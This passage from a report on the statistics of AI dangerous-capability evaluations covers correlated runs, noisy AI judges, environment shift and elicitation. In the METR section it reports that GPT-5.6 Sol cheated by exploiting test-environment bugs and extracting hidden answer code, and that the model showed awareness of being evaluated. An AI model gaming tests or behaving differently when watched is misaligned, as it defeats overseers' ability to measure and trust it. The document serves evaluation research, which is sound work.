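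A single run has variance v = p(1 − p). The sum of m runs on one task has variance mv from the separate runs, plus m(m − 1)ρv from the correlations between them. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average score:

(v/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Medical researchers make the same correction when they assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains. Averaging over K independent tasks divides the variance by K, so the effective sample size is

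Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 100 tasks, ten runs on each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent runs. This is less than the 200 needed to distinguish 20% from 30%. More attempts at the same tasks cannot raise the effective sample size to 200, because it always stays below K/ρ, which here is 100/0.5 = 200.

| Runs on each of 100 tasks | Total runs | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.75 |
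|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 154 | 133 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 182 | 129 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 326 | 198 | 133 |
| No limit | – | 333 | 200 | 133 |

A developer that ignores the correlation and treats the 1,000 runs as independent will set the trigger too close to the danger line. If it aims for a 5% chance of missing a crossing, the actual chance is about 24%.

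These values of ρ are realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 64 times on each question in two benchmarks. On FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across models. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. A developer therefore has to estimate ρ again for each model.

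On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.56, so its 3,392 runs were worth about 93 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues report a 95% interval of 8.7 points on either side of the estimate. The ordinary standard error, which they also present, would give an interval of 1.4 points on either side.

Estimating ρ takes several runs per task. With only two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the same questions was 0.65 instead of 0.56, because some of the random variation in the results looked like a difference between questions.

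### New tasks or more repeats

For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats. At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 independent runs if each is on a different task, 667 if the developer runs 500 tasks twice each, and 182 if it runs 100 tasks ten times each. Similarly, if a model always causes harm on 1% of prompts and never on the others, the developer needs 299 different prompts to exclude that rate, and repeating them adds nothing.

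But new tasks cost money. If writing a task costs as much as r runs, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

m = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

runs per task. At ρ = 0.5, ten runs per task is the right number when a task costs as much as 100 runs. When a task costs as much as four runs, two are enough.

Repeats also help when the developer has no unused tasks left. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a benchmark whose questions have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so ρ is one third. Two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

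If the developer cares only about the tasks it tests, such as attacks on its own network, differences between those tasks do not add sampling error. The remaining variance is (1 − ρ)v divided by the total number of runs, so every repeat counts as a full additional observation. The developer also needs repeats to find out that a model succeeds at a particular task in 2% of attempts.

Different tasks can be correlated too. Miller, of Anthropic, calculated standard errors for the company's models on benchmarks with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was about three times as large when he accounted for the grouping as when he treated the questions as independent. The benchmark therefore gave about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into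 several languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large. A hundred hacking tasks built from five templates could be correlated in the same way.

Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In one of his examples, the model's success rates on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance with one run per question stays the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The evaluator is also measuring a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

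### When the scorer makes mistakes

Evaluators often rely on an automatic scorer, such as a second language model that judges the first one's outputs. Let the scorer's true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is p, the scorer will report a rate of

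FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

The gap between the reported acceptable and dangerous rates is therefore the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, and the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR)². With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, true rates of 20% and 30% are reported as 26% and 34%, and the developer needs about 350 runs instead of 200 to distinguish them. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, the same true rates are reported as 40% and 45%, and the developer needs about 1,060 runs.

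These numbers are enough only if the developer knows the scorer's error rates and adjusts the trigger. Suppose the scorer misses 30% of successes and the developer keeps the original trigger of just under 25%. A dangerous model with a true success rate of 30% then has a reported rate of 21%, and passes about 90% of the time with 200 runs and almost every time with 2,000.

False positives matter most when harm is rare. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never causes harm has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 clean runs. People can check the few flagged outputs by hand, so this problem is fairly easy to fix. Finding the harmful outputs that the scorer missed takes much more work, because they are mixed in with all the other unflagged outputs.

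### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that corrects for the scorer's mistakes. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for absent abilities, it clears a model only if the results would be improbable at a failure rate of L (the limit) or higher. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small random set of the model's outputs (the calibration set). Let n₁ be the number they label as failures and n₀ the number they label as acceptable.
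2. The AI judge labels the same outputs, and the evaluator estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from the comparison.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger set of N outputs.
4. The evaluator clears the model if the judge's reported failure rate on the large set is below a corrected threshold.

With a 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model, the corrected threshold is

q − 1.645 · √[ q(1 − q)/N + L² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ],

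where q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · L is the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. The first term under the square root shrinks as the judge labels more outputs. The other two shrink only as people label more.

In the agent example, each completed dangerous task counts as a failure in this sense, and L is 30%. If people label 100 results, of which 20 are failures, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% labels 10,000, the corrected threshold is 28.9%. A model at the acceptable rate of 20% has a reported rate of about 26%, and the test clears it 82% of the time. Labelling an unlimited number of results with the judge would increase this only to 83%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the test would clear the model almost every time.

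An evaluator who ignored the judge and used only the 100 human labels would clear the same model about 73% of the time, so this judge helps slightly. But with a judge that has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the corrected test clears the model only 42% of the time, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge's 10,000 labels. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when a judge is good enough to help.

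They tested the method on two datasets of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying harmful answers. The rate of wrongly clearing a model stayed within the 5% limit. With good judges, the corrected test cleared acceptable models considerably more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with poor judges. This rival method uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates. Both methods fell well short of a test given the judge's exact error rates.

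Feng and colleagues describe their 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. If people label 100 outputs and find one failure, the estimated TPR is either 0% or 100%. The second term under the square root is then zero, so the formula doesn't account for the uncertainty of an estimate based on a single output.

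A developer would also need to label new outputs for each checkpoint. A judge that catches 90% of an early model's harmful outputs may catch a smaller share of a later model's if they are better disguised.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the evaluator has to decide what should count as a success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

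METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Switching from the first scoring rule to the last raises the estimate at least 24-fold, or about 4.6 doublings. The interval around the standard estimate of 11.3 hours covers only three doublings. If horizons double every four months, the difference between scoring rules equals about a year and a half of progress. More runs could narrow the interval, but they would not determine which rule to use.

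The 71-hour estimate has a different problem. METR discarded the cheating attempts and was left with no data for several informative long tasks, so the sampling error is very large. Additional attempts at those tasks without cheating would reduce this error, if METR could get them.

If the developer followed the proposal to halt at a two-month horizon, with a trigger of about 80 hours, it would let GPT-5.6 Sol continue under the first two rules and halt it under the third. None of the rules is obviously right. A model that extracts a hidden answer has not shown that it can do days of research, but it may have been able to solve the task without cheating. For a threshold on hacking ability, some of these exploits might count as evidence of danger.

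METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgement seems reasonable, but it does not rest on the three estimates. A developer that has promised to halt training at a given time horizon should decide how to score cheating before seeing the results, because it could otherwise pick the rule that lets training continue.

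### Testing in one environment and deploying in another

A developer can score every run correctly and still measure performance on the wrong tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when results from one mix of tasks, which they call an environment, can certify a model's performance on others. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average failure rate in each of m environments to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all m estimates are that accurate.

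If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² runs, which is no better than testing each one separately. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw tasks from a single mix q and reweight the results. To estimate the failure rate in environment p, the evaluator multiplies each result on task z by p(z)/q(z), the task's frequency in p divided by its frequency in q.

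Suppose 1% of test prompts are in a particular language, compared with 20% of prompts in deployment. Each result in that language then counts 20 times, and each of the others about 0.8 times. A few results have a large effect, so the estimate is noisy. The χ² divergence measures this:

χ²(p‖q) = average over tasks from q of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

The χ² divergence between the two mixes of languages is about 3.6, so the variance of each reweighted result is at most 1 + χ², or 4.6, compared with at most 1 for a result from deployment itself. If only one test prompt in 10,000 were in that language, the limit on the variance would be about 400, and if none were, reweighting would be impossible.

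The evaluator can do much better by choosing the test mix with both environments in mind. If about 10.5% of test prompts are in the language, the χ² divergence is only about 0.1 for each environment. No other mix makes the larger of the two divergences smaller, so the environments' χ²-radius is about 0.1. The χ²-radius V of a set of environments is the largest divergence from the test mix to any of them, minimized over all possible test mixes.

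Wu and colleagues prove that a number of runs of order

(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to certify all the environments. Their method divides the reweighted results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages, so that a few heavily weighted results cannot dominate. When V is small, adding environments is cheap because m appears only inside a logarithm. They also prove that this logarithm is unavoidable in some cases.

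A matching lower limit of order V/ε² applies to evaluators who draw tasks from a fixed mix. It assumes that no environment puts far more weight on extremely rare tasks than the test mix does. Whether the limit holds without this assumption is an open question.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows every environment in advance. A developer rarely knows how people will use a model next year, and more runs from today's test mix cannot reveal a use that the mix leaves out.

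### Failures that black-box tests cannot find

A claim that a model *never* fails is much harder to support than a claim about its average performance. Wu and colleagues studied this for Boolean circuits (simple programs that map a string of bits to 0 or 1) tested by evaluators with black-box access, who see a circuit's outputs but not how it works. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. One circuit never fails, and another fails on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who tries 137 million inputs has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block, and otherwise cannot tell the two circuits apart.

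The second circuit is still small enough to be realistic, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. Some kinds of model are easier to check. If the evaluator knows that every incorrect model in a family gives the wrong answer on half of all inputs, a few random tests are enough. Evaluators have no such guarantee for language models.

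Two failures in a billion inputs matter if attackers can find them or if the inputs that cause them are common in real use, but otherwise they may not. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines behaviour that is rare in testing but common in use, such as how a self-driving car behaves in snow when its tests included almost none. If an evaluation is so small that it will probably miss the relevant situation, no method of analysing the outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. The possible error grows with how common the situation is in use and how much harm it causes.

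A model's ability to detect tests could be enough to make it behave differently in them than in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the model behaved better because of the test, but if it did, more runs in the same environment would not reveal it. To find out, a developer would have to make the tests more like real use, inspect the model's internal workings, or monitor it after deployment.

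### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A measured success rate depends on the prompt, the tools, the token limit and any safeguards that make the model refuse. If an attacker later finds a better prompt or pays for more tokens, the model may succeed more often than it did in the evaluation. AISI expected this for its simulated network attack. More runs with the same setup estimate the model's success rate with that setup more precisely, but that rate may be well below what the model can achieve with better elicitation.

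If poor prompts cause an agent to fail a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete, a dangerous model with a true success rate of 30% will score 20%, the same as an acceptable model with good prompts. An evaluator can show that elicitation was weak by finding a better setup, but can't rule out that one exists just because the search found nothing.

Evaluators can remove some obvious obstacles. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), access to the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide for outside evaluators on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR also believes that the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, which can affect the scoring.

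METR has used judgement to allow for later improvement, without subtracting a fixed margin. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating without human control. That leaves some room for better elicitation. METR later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement, with a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

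A developer with a numerical danger line could add an explicit allowance for better elicitation to its buffer, as it would for growth between checks. In the agent example, an allowance of five points raises the number of runs needed from 200 to about 750, and an allowance of ten points uses up the whole gap.

To estimate the allowance, the developer could retest older models with the best current prompts and tools and record how much their scores rise above the original results. This estimate could still be too low for a new model, because nobody has yet had a year to find better ways of using it.
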